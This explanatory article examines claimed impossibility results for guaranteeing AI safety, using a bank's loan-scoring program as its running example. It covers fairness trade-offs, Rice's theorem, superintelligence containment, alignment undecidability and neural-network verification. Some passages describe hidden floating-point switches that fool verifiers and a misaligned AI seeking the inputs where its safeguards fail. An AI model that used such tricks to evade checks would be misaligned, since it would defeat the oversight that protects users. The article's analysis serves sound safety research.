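# Whether a stable AI is possible, and the limits on guaranteeing AI reliability

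## What it means to call an AI stable or guaranteed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that recognise images, answer questions, score applications or carry out longer tasks on a user's behalf. Most current ones learn their behaviour from data, in a process called training, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This makes them harder to check than, for example, an old-fashioned scoring table, which a bank can read line by line. A neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI, consists of thousands to billions of numbers set during training, and reading them reveals little about how the program will treat a new case.

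Researchers have therefore asked whether anyone can guarantee that such a system is safe or correct, and some have published proofs that certain guarantees are impossible. The proofs come from computability theory (the study of what algorithms can decide), high-dimensional geometry, statistics, reliability engineering and logic. Most use the same few words, "stable", "reliable" and "safe", but they concern different properties and rest on different assumptions.

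To distinguish these meanings, suppose a bank screens loan applications with a program. The program reads an applicant's income, debts and credit history and produces a score, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank approves every application that scores at least 0.7.

### Three senses of "stable"

Input stability, also called robustness, means that a small change in input causes at most a small change in output. For example, one extra dollar of income should not move an applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.2. Formally, the score s has this property if |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for any two applications x and x′, where d measures how far apart they are and L is a fixed number (this is called a Lipschitz condition). The bank can require this of the score but not of the decision, because if the program approves some people and refuses others, two nearly identical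 applications somewhere between an approved one and a refused one will get different results. A sensible requirement for the decision therefore has to exclude cases close to the cut-off.

"Stable" can also mean that the system behaves the same way over time, for example by giving the same application the same answer on Monday and on Friday. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured this consistency separately from input stability. The researchers ran 15 language models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². A model that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, while one that fails every time scores 1, so the measure is no substitute for accuracy.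 Consistency of outcome was low across all the models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. Input stability, which the researchers tested by rewording the instructions without changing their meaning, varied widely between models. The study covers two sets of tasks and one software set-up for each, so the figures may not apply to other uses.

Consistency across versions is a further requirement. If the bank retrains its program on this year's loans, the result is a different program with the same name. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a change of model, prompt, tool or workflow calls for retesting whatever it affects, because evidence about the previous configuration may no longer hold.

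A system has goal stability if it pursues the same goals after it modifies itself or builds a successor. This matters little for a fixed scoring program. But suppose the bank lets the program retrain itself on the loans it has approved, to lower the default rate. After some rounds it might refuse nearly everyone, which would lower defaults but isn't what the bank wanted. Pan and colleagues note that a self-changing system can alter both its performance and the process that generates its later improvements, so an error in one round can shape the next.

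### Specifications, operating conditions and kinds of guarantee

Before anyone can guarantee anything about the loan program, the bank has to write a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. One plausible clause is monotonicity, which requires that if two applications differ only in credit history, the one with the better history does not get the lower score. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes constraints of this kind in credit scoring. Another clause is individual fairness, under which two similar applicants get similar treatment whatever their race, sex or age. A proof that the program meets these clauses covers nothing else. If the specification doesn't forbid lending people more than they can afford, the program may do so and still meet it.

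The bank must also state the operating conditions, meaning which situations the program will meet in use and how often. A program tested on salaried employees may do badly on the self-employed. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, states the operating conditions and documents the evidence. In their view, the evidence counts only while those conditions stay materially the same. They also count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. The bank's specification should therefore say whether the program may refer a case to a loan officer.

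Guarantees vary in strength. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set, such as every application with an income between $0 and $500,000. It applies equally to rare and common inputs in that set.

A statistical guarantee is a bound on how often a system fails, given with a confidence level and for specified operating conditions. If the bank tests the program on 3,000 randomly drawn applications and finds no failures, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the program fails on fewer than one application in 1,000. This is because a program with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The bank would still not know which applications the program gets wrong, and the guarantee does not cover next year's applicants if they differ from this year's.

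A conditional guarantee has the form "if A holds, then G holds." For example, a program might be guaranteed never to approve a loan above four times the applicant's income, provided that the income on the form is true. Strictly speaking, every guarantee is conditional. Even a proof about a network's arithmetic assumes that the computer does the arithmetic correctly. The important questions are which assumptions a guarantee needs and whether anyone checks them.

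### Four questions about an impossibility claim

Someone who claims that "safe AI is impossible" may mean that no safe system can exist, that no algorithm can find one, that no one can prove a given system is safe, or that tests cannot demonstrate its safety.

**Existence.** A table that adds points for a better credit history and never subtracts them is a monotone loan program, so such programs exist. Some other specifications are impossible to meet. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions on scores given to two groups of people. Calibration requires that, within each group, 80 per cent of the people who score 0.8 repay, and likewise for every other score. The two balance conditions require that people who will repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who will default do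 too.

The proof needs only a pair of equations. Say group A has 100 applicants of whom 80 will repay, and group B has 100 of whom 50 will. Calibration makes the total of the scores in each group equal to the number who repay. Let y be the average score of repayers and x that of defaulters; balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Then:

- group A: 20x + 80y = 80, so x = 4(1 − y)
- group B: 50x + 50y = 50, so x = 1 − y

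Both equations hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so the program must predict every repayment and every default correctly. If the groups repaid at the same rate, the two equations would be identical and the conflict would disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues show that these are the only two exceptions. They also show that an approximate version of the limit applies when the conditions are met only approximately, and that the limit holds whether a computer or a loan officer assigns the scores.

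If no system can meet a specification, that settles the other three questions, since nobody can find or certify a system that does not exist. But a different specification may still be achievable. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues point to concurrent work that meets counterparts of both balance conditions for yes-or-no predictions by giving up calibration.

A system can exist even when the usual methods fail to produce it. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove that accurate and stable neural networks exist for certain classification problems, but that training a network with dimensions fixed in advance yields one that is either inaccurate or unstable. They state that this does not make the problem unsolvable, but that solving it requires a different method.

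The loan program could be trained by other methods. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) reviews a procedure that penalises violations of monotonicity during training, checks the result, and raises the penalty until the check finds none. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) begins training from networks that a separate program has already proved individually fair for every possible input. Ordinary training on one of the paper's data sets, about law-school students, produced a network that violated individual fairness in more than 74 per cent of cases.

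Finding a suitable score can also be possible in principle but too slow in practice. When two groups repay at the same rate, giving everyone the same score meets all three of Kleinberg's conditions but gives the bank no information about individuals. If everyone with the same form must get the same score, deciding whether a more informative score also meets the conditions is NP-complete. Brute force works for small cases, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast for every large one.

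**Proving.** Suppose the bank already has a trained network and wants to know whether it is monotone. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024), which takes loan approval as its example, relies on a limit on how fast the network's slope can change. With such a limit, checks at separate points can prove the result for all the inputs between them. If the score rises with credit history at a slope of 0.2 at some point, and the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, it cannot turn negative within a distance of 0.1. Checking enough points makes these neighbourhoods overlap and cover the whole range.

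For individual fairness, *Fairify* (2022) divides the possible inputs into parts, simplifies the network for each part, and returns either a proof or a counterexample, which is a pair of similar applicants whom the network treats differently. Its evaluation covered 25 real-world networks. Proofs of this kind can require a lot of computation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* shows that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity takes as much computation as certifying its input stability. A bank may still be able to run such a check if its network is small.

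Testing can refute monotonicity with a single pair of applications in the wrong order, but it can establish monotonicity only if the tests cover every case. A form with four fields of ten possible values each has 10,000 versions, and the bank can try them all. With 20 fields of 100 values there are 10⁴⁰ versions, so the bank can test only a sample. Sampling can support only a statistical guarantee, and it takes an impractical number of samples when the required failure rate is extremely low. A property that testing can't establish may still be provable. The points table can be proved monotonic in one line, because no entry for a better credit history is negative.

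### "Every", "some" and "usually"

Many misreadings of impossibility results come from mixing up the order of "every" and "some". Rice's theorem, a result from computability theory, has the form "no method can tell, for every program, whether it is safe". This means that each method fails on some program, which may differ from method to method and may be one that nobody would ever use. "Nobody can show any program to be safe" is a different claim, and the points table is a counterexample to it.

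Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI, but he grants that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully verifiable. (Nine squares that are empty or hold one of two marks allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions.) He concentrates on the hardest case, a self-improving system far more intelligent than people, because a solution there would cover the easier cases too. He is right about that, but failure in the hardest case would not show that a simpler system, such as a loan program, cannot be controlled, and he leaves the easier cases to future work. He also quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observes that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone might ever think of, so one working example refutes it.

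Two results about learning also differ in this kind of order. Under the No-Free-Lunch theorem, in the version that Bastounis and colleagues discuss, each learning algorithm fails on some task, which may differ from one algorithm to another. Their own theorem is much stronger, because it establishes that there are particular tasks on which every fixed choice of network dimensions leads to an unstable or unsuccessful network, given enough data relative to the network's size. It does not establish that lending is one of those tasks.

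Similarly, showing that some input defeats a system doesn't show that the system usually fails. Suppose the bank's program breaks monotonicity for one rare combination of debts and credit history, which appears once in 100,000 applications. The worst-case guarantee is false, even though the program is right 99.999 per cent of the time. Whether the bank should worry depends on who chooses the inputs. If the flaw raises scores, and a dishonest broker learns of it and submits that combination every day, the one-in-100,000 rate no longer holds.

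### What makes a guarantee impossible

Impossibility results also have different causes, and knowing the cause helps identify the assumption that matters. Sometimes two cases look alike. If two loan applicants submit identical forms and only one of them will repay, no program that reads only the form can judge both correctly. In other cases, desirable properties conflict, as in Kleinberg's theorem, or the computation takes too long, as with the NP-complete question above. Other results concern induction, the step from past cases to new ones. Past loans fit many rules that disagree about future applicants, and without some assumption about the future, there is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

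The remaining group consists of purely deductive proofs by contradiction. These results seem the most final, but they need the closest reading because their definitions can hide important assumptions. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy gives a short proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system more intelligent than any person. If a person could, that person could make the same decisions as the system and would be equally intelligent, which contradicts the definition of the system as more intelligent than any person.

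The argument assumes that the person works unaided. Someone with a copy of a deterministic program can run it on the same input and learn its decision in advance without becoming more intelligent. Yampolskiy also accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance, and that the developers of a chess program can expect it to try to win even if they don't know what moves it will make. He further concludes that unpredictability rules out 100 per cent safe AI forever, but this assumes that safety requires predicting each action. The loan program shows that this assumption is not always true, because the bank can prove that a better credit history never lowers a score without knowing what score any applicant will get.

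## Deciding from its code whether a program is safe

Suppose the bank wants a tool that reads the code of any loan program and reports "safe" or "unsafe" before the program handles any applications. No tool can do this correctly for every program. The proof uses an older result about a simpler question, whether a program ever stops.

### The halting problem

A program that counts down from ten to zero stops, or halts. A program that starts at zero and keeps adding 1 until the total is negative runs forever. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program P halts on a given input x. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case, which means the problem is undecidable.

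The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an algorithm H always returns the correct answer. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own code as input. D runs forever if H returns "halts", and stops if H returns "runs forever". When D reads its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H returns about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so an algorithm that is always correct cannot exist.

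Running P is not enough to decide whether it halts, because a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next one. For example, a short program can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and mathematicians have been trying to settle that conjecture since 1742.

### From halting to safety

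Now suppose the bank has a checker that returns "safe" for every program that never does harm and "unsafe" for every other program. Let "harm" mean sending the bank's reserves to a stranger. The checker would solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q, which first simulates P on x without access to any account, and then sends the reserves away.
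3. If P halts on x, Q reaches the transfer and does harm. If P runs forever, Q never gets that far and is harmless.
4. Give the code of Q to the checker. "Unsafe" means that P halts on x, and "safe" means that it doesn't.

No checker can decide from the code of every program whether that program is safe, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. For any program P, we can write a program Q that simulates P and then does something unsafe if P halts. Q is safe exactly if P never halts, so the checker could determine whether P halts by examining Q's code, without anyone running Q. For example, if P searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts when it finds one, Q is safe exactly if the conjecture is true.

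Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The proof differs in only one step. If a program that runs forever without doing anything has the property, Q simulates P and then acts like some program that lacks it. Otherwise, Q simulates P and then acts like some program that has it. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as how many lines it has or whether it contains a transfer command, which a tool can easily check.

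Rice's paper appeared in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина and others reported that a study in that journal showed AI can never be fully safe, but the report gives no authors or title, and the only theorem it names is Rice's. No new paper matching the description has been found, so the reports probably presented a 73-year-old theorem about arbitrary programs as a new discovery about AI.

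The derivation rules out a checker that always finishes, never approves a harmful program and never rejects a safe one. A checker can meet any two of these requirements. If it doesn't have to finish, it can run Q on more and more inputs for more and more steps and report any harm that occurs. It will eventually catch every harmful program, but it will run forever on a safe one. If it is allowed to reject safe programs, it can reject every program whose code contains a transfer command. This checker always finishes, and it never approves a harmful program if there is no other way to move money. It answers either "safe" or "not shown safe", and a developer who gets the second answer has to rewrite the program or do without approval.

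Proofs have a similar limit. If a method of proof never proved anything false and could prove every safe program safe, the bank could search through all possible proofs while also searching for harm. One of the searches would always succeed, so together they would form the impossible checker. Therefore, any method that never proves anything false must fail to prove some safe programs safe.

### Containing a superintelligence

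In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the halting argument to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. They define containment as a control procedure that lets a program R act on the state of the world D if and only if this will not harm humans. Such a procedure must decide whether R will do harm given D. They then construct a program that, like Q above, runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

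That theorem does not depend on intelligence, because the harmful program needs only two instructions. Superintelligence becomes relevant through a further assumption, which is that R can simulate any other program, D can contain any program, and R's language includes an operation that harms humans. If R runs whatever program it finds in D and then performs the harmful operation, no algorithm can sort the harmful states of the world from the harmless ones, even though R is a single fixed program.

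But a system that can simulate every program need not behave like this. A spreadsheet may be able to carry out any computation, yet it can't move the bank's money if the bank gives it no access to the accounts. The assumption leaves out the difference between what a system can compute and what it does.

The definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the control procedure to permit every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. A procedure that blocked any action it couldn't show to be harmless would prevent all the harm, but it would also block some harmless and useful actions. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the extreme case, complete isolation of the AI, and object that it might mean losing the AI's enormous potential benefits. Many other procedures lie between complete isolation and their perfect procedure, and computability theory gives no estimate of how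 much useful work each would block.

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge objected that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. CSER pointed out that engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day and have formally verified an operating system. It compared this to mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement.

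Alfonseca and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as train schedulers, but argue that a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as input. The language can't be the obstacle, since nearly all ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete and the bank's points table can be proved monotone in any of them. The open-ended input is a more serious difficulty. Whether engineers could write a very capable system in a form they can check remains open, and Rice's theorem doesn't settle it.

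Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of a busy beaver, a very small program that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. When they wrote, the record among programs with five states (roughly, five instructions) was 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs had neither halted nor been proved to run forever. Even tiny programs can therefore be very hard to predict. But specific cases can be settled even though the general problem is undecidable. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state cases with a machine-checked proof and confirmed the record.

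Other writers draw broader conclusions from the same mathematics. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, combines the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues with several others and concludes that containment is impossible, but she defines complete control as full prediction of an AI's actions plus safety in every possible scenario. She recommends monitoring and approximate verification. ScienceBlog reports on a paper by Zenil and colleagues that also uses the halting problem, and suggests that if the paper is right, safety research is aiming at a target that doesn't exist. That follows only if the target is a method that works for every possible agent. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, are more careful. They class Rice's theorem and the containment result as impossibilities of deduction, and conclude that such results rule out 100 per cent guarantees.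 Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) study a different requirement, that a system never give a false answer.

### Building from parts already proved aligned

An AI system is aligned if it does what its designers intend. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that the designers have already written their intentions into a judge function, which takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even then, no verifier can tell for every AI model whether all its outputs are acceptable. Their informal proof uses a model that contains the verifier, runs it on the model's own code, and produces a bad output if and only if the verifier approves the model. This model works like program D, except that it misbehaves where D would run forever.

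Unlike Haider, Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should start with a few components proved to be aligned and combine them only by operations proved to preserve alignment, instead of trying to verify arbitrary models after the fact. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many of them, but the method will miss some aligned systems built differently.

Most of the effort goes into showing that the operations preserve the property. For example, suppose one component raises a customer's credit limit by at most 10 per cent per request, and another resubmits requests automatically. Each may be acceptable alone, but together they can raise the limit indefinitely. The clearest example from Melo and colleagues is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then halts, so any finite stack of layers also halts. This guarantee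 is far weaker than a guarantee of alignment.

They also propose a filter. The judge function checks each output of the model, and if the output fails, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. The bank could enforce its rule against lending more than four times an applicant's stated income by having the last line of the program turn any larger loan into a refusal. The rule then holds whatever network comes before that line, so nobody has to analyse the network.

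For this to work, the network has to halt, every input needs at least one acceptable output, and the judge function has to capture what the bank wants. Melo and colleagues call the last condition the main practical difficulty. A judge function that checks one output at a time could approve ten loans to the same applicant, each below the limit. The problem grows when a language model runs in a loop as an agent, because the loop may never end and checking single outputs doesn't cover its overall effect. Melo and colleagues would therefore force every system into a final state after a limited number of steps.

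Melo and colleagues claim that alignment and other properties become decidable for a class of systems that always halts, but this requires a further condition. Consider a program that reads a number n, simulates another program P for n steps, and does harm if P has halted by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe for all n only if P runs forever, so deciding whether it is safe is as hard as the halting problem. A step limit fixed in advance, like the counter they suggest, avoids this problem. A program that stops within 1,000 steps can read only a limited amount of input, so there are finitely many cases to check.

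### Machines with finite memory

Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ configurations. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, each configuration determines the next. A machine with three bits has eight configurations, so if it hasn't halted after eight steps, it must have repeated one and will cycle forever. Following a machine for 2ⁿ steps therefore reveals everything it will ever do. New inputs add more paths to follow, but the number of configurations stays finite. Safety is therefore decidable in principle for every real computer, provided that n includes any outside storage the computer can use.

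Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger one, and checking that one would take a still bigger one. This overstates the memory needed, because for a machine without new input the checker needs little more than a copy of the machine's memory and an n-bit counter. Time is the real obstacle. At a billion billion steps per second, 2⁸⁰ steps take two weeks. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations, more than the estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has billions of bits.

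There are too many configurations to check one by one, but a proof can cover all of them at once. For example, if a program can move money only through a transfer command, and its code contains no such command and cannot change itself, the program moves no money in any of its 2ⁿ configurations. Whether a similar shortcut exists for a trained neural network depends on the network and the property to be proved.

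### The Alignment Trap

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that safety is out of reach for finite systems too. His starting point is what he calls the enumeration paradox, which has four premises:

- Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task.
- A safe system must obey rules that nobody can specify in full, such as "avoid harm".
- To teach a system a rule, developers need comprehensive examples of it.
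- To produce comprehensive examples, they must already know the whole rule.

Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The first premise is often true of the task, but that doesn't make the safety rule equally hard to state. Nobody can list the rules for judging who will repay a loan, but the four-times-income limit is easy to write down. The second premise is plausible for "avoid harm", but false for the income limit. The third conflicts with the purpose of learning, which Yao describes as generalising from examples. If the examples had to cover every case, there would be nothing left to generalise to. As for the fourth, people can often judge individual cases without being able to state a rule, as when they recognise a face.

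A weaker conclusion still holds. If nobody can state a rule, a finite set of examples can't guarantee that a system will follow it in every new case. This is the problem of induction, and it does not rule out adding safeguards that aren't learned, such as the filter.

Yao's computational claim has a sounder basis. A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether a program is safe on all inputs of m bits is in coNP because one harmful input proves the "no". To show that the problem is among the hardest in the class, Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a program whose input bits set those variables. The program acts safely exactly when the formula is true, so it is safe on all 2ᵐ inputs only if the formula is always true. Testing whether a formula is always true is known to be coNP-complete,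 which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP.

Nobody knows such a method or has proved that none exists. The question of whether one exists is equivalent to P versus NP, which Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes as still open. The article also shows that a single large case can be solved without such a method. Checking every possible route through 24,978 places in Sweden would have been infeasible, but Keld Helsgaun found a round trip in 2003, and by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists, using computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine.

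The abstract of *The Alignment Trap* extends the hardness result to "non-zero error tolerances", but the proof covers only tolerances below 2⁻ᵐ, where 2ᵐ is the number of possible inputs. A single bad input exceeds such a tolerance, so the proof covers only systems that are allowed no errors. Yao argues that high-stakes uses need an error rate of about 10⁻⁹, and that this is in the intractable range for complex enough systems. By his formula, that is true only if m is 29 or less, which means at most about 537 million inputs, few enough for a computer to try them all. When m is 30 or more, the theorem no longer applies at that tolerance. Counting the bad inputs exactly may still be hard, but random tests can then provide a statistical guarantee.

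Several of the other proofs contain errors. Yao claims that safe settings of a network's parameters have measure zero, so that a randomly chosen setting is almost certain to be unsafe. He argues that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. But he also assumes that the safety margin changes continuously, so a network with some margin stays safe if the change is small enough. As a counterexample, a score equal to w times credit history is monotone for every w above zero, which is half of all possible settings. In Yao's own experiment, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372 per cent) met his safety threshold, where measure zero would predict none. A theorem meant to extend the result to non-zero tolerances depends on the claim that every policy meeting a loose standard also meets a strict one, when only the reverse is true.

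Another proof is meant to show that finding a harmful input would take astronomical effort if a program contained a hidden cryptographic trigger. But about half of all inputs set off the trigger in this proof, so twenty random tests would all miss it only about one time in a million.

Yao defends his focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable, misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to require safety on every input, just as the bank should worry about a dishonest broker. But it is no reason to assume that the program is among the hardest to check, which is what coNP-completeness concerns. Although an adversary may choose the inputs, the developer chooses which program to deploy. Even if an untrusted AI wrote the program and deliberately made it hard to analyse, the bank could refuse to run it until someone had shown it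 to be safe.

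## Proving properties of a particular system

The bank only needs to know whether the one network it plans to use is safe, so it doesn't need a checker that works for every program. Rice's theorem does not rule out checking an ordinary neural network, because the network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. Programs called verifiers can often determine whether such a network is safe.

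A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. The region might contain every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph. The verifier returns a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". It is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property.

### Bounding and splitting

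In many networks, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Without ReLU or something like it, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, and its maximum over a region would be easy to find.

Suppose the bank buys scores x₁ and x₂ from two credit agencies, each between 0 and 1, and a tiny network measures how far they disagree:

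y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If the agencies give 0.9 and 0.6, the first term is 0.3, the second is 0, and y is 0.3. The bank wants a proof that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method passes intervals through the network. Since both scores lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, and the first ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1. The second does too, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove what the bank wants. The true maximum is 1, reached when one agency gives 1 and the other gives 0. The interval method overshoots because it adds the largest values of the two ReLUs, although they can't both be positive at once.

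Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ removes the error:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first ReLU is 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1.

The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1.

A straight-line bound would have made the split unnecessary. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never exceeds the line (z + 1)/2. Applying this bound to both neurons gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1, because the x₁ and x₂ terms cancel. In larger networks, straight-line bounds are often too loose as well, so modern verifiers combine them with splitting.

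A neuron is undecided if its bounds allow both a positive and a negative input. With n undecided neurons, there may be 2ⁿ cases to check. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Their algorithm considers a neuron's positive and negative cases separately only when it has to, and in practice it could ignore many neurons. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

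Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, because a network, like the programs in Yao's proof, can encode a logical formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. This only works if every input is exactly 0 or 1, so the network also computes a penalty for each input x, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. One output adds up the clauses and another adds up the penalties. The formula can be true exactly when some input makes every clause true with no penalty, and deciding whether a formula can be true is a standard NP-complete problem.

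Even so, verifiers can settle many individual cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 13 competing verifiers settled all 100 test cases in which a network encoded a random formula with up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers can handle

The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, and eleven entered in 2026. A team earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample within the time limit and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

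The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds and splitting on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Ladner and colleagues give these results for it, among others:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit per problem | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | The controller keeps a simulated drone stable | About 30 seconds on average | 80 of 80 |
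| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is correct in stated situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small changes to an image leave its label the same | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels leave the label the same | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

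Verification tools have become much better at solving the ACAS Xu problems. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all of them in under two minutes each.

"Settled" includes finding that the property is false. For the sentence classifier, the winner found 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the classifier uses them to label the sentence, for example to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. The verifier checks every point in a box around the numbers produced by known rewordings of the sentence. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence produces. A proof covers only the small classifier, not the language model.

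The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems change only a single pixel, which leaves few neurons undecided. The winner failed to solve more than a third of a set of 60 problems on much smaller image classifiers, although the developers had trained those networks to be easy to verify. The organisers had deliberately included many hard cases, but even in an ordinary sample, 14 per cent of the problems for one of these networks remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. Training for verification can also reduce accuracy. The networks that had to withstand the largest changes classified only about 57 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

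Language models and many recent image models are transformers, which are harder to bound because they multiply computed quantities together. The image transformers that the competition set aside for this problem are deliberately small, with at most 76,000 parameters, and label only about 60 per cent of images correctly.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies its method to GPT-2, a larger language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The method certified, for 40 per cent of 50 inputs, that a very small change to the numbers representing the text would not change the predicted next word. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. With a lower factor, it certified 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were false.

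Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish the models' sizes, but Kimi K2, a 2025 model that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16. The properties people want to prove also differ greatly. A proof that one photograph keeps its label under specified changes doesn't cover any other photograph or show that the label is right. For a large language model, people may want to prove that it never helps anyone build a weapon, but nobody has written that down as a condition on the model's outputs.

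### Rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has room for 53 significant binary digits. The number 2⁵³ + 1 needs 54, so the computer rounds it to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, the computer therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ but 1 for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to show why a network's output can depend on the machine that runs it. The order of additions may even vary between runs on the same machine if it does many of them in parallel.

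Small rounding errors rarely matter when a proof leaves a wide margin. If the bank's proof shows that y is at most 1 and the limit is 1.5, an error in the sixteenth digit changes nothing. But someone may exploit rounding deliberately. A dishonest contractor could multiply the term 1 − (2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³) by a large number and secretly add the result to every score. In exact arithmetic the term is zero, so a verifier can prove that the network is safe. On the bank's computer, rounding makes the term 1, so every applicant gets a loan.

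Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic, and got wrong results from every verifier they tested. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not solve this, because the network would still round its calculations when in use. The verifier would have to allow for every order of operations that the hardware running the network might use, which they argue is much harder to compute.

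Another solution is to change the network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) suggests quantised networks, which restrict the numbers they use to avoid these rounding problems. The proof and the computer can then use the same arithmetic.

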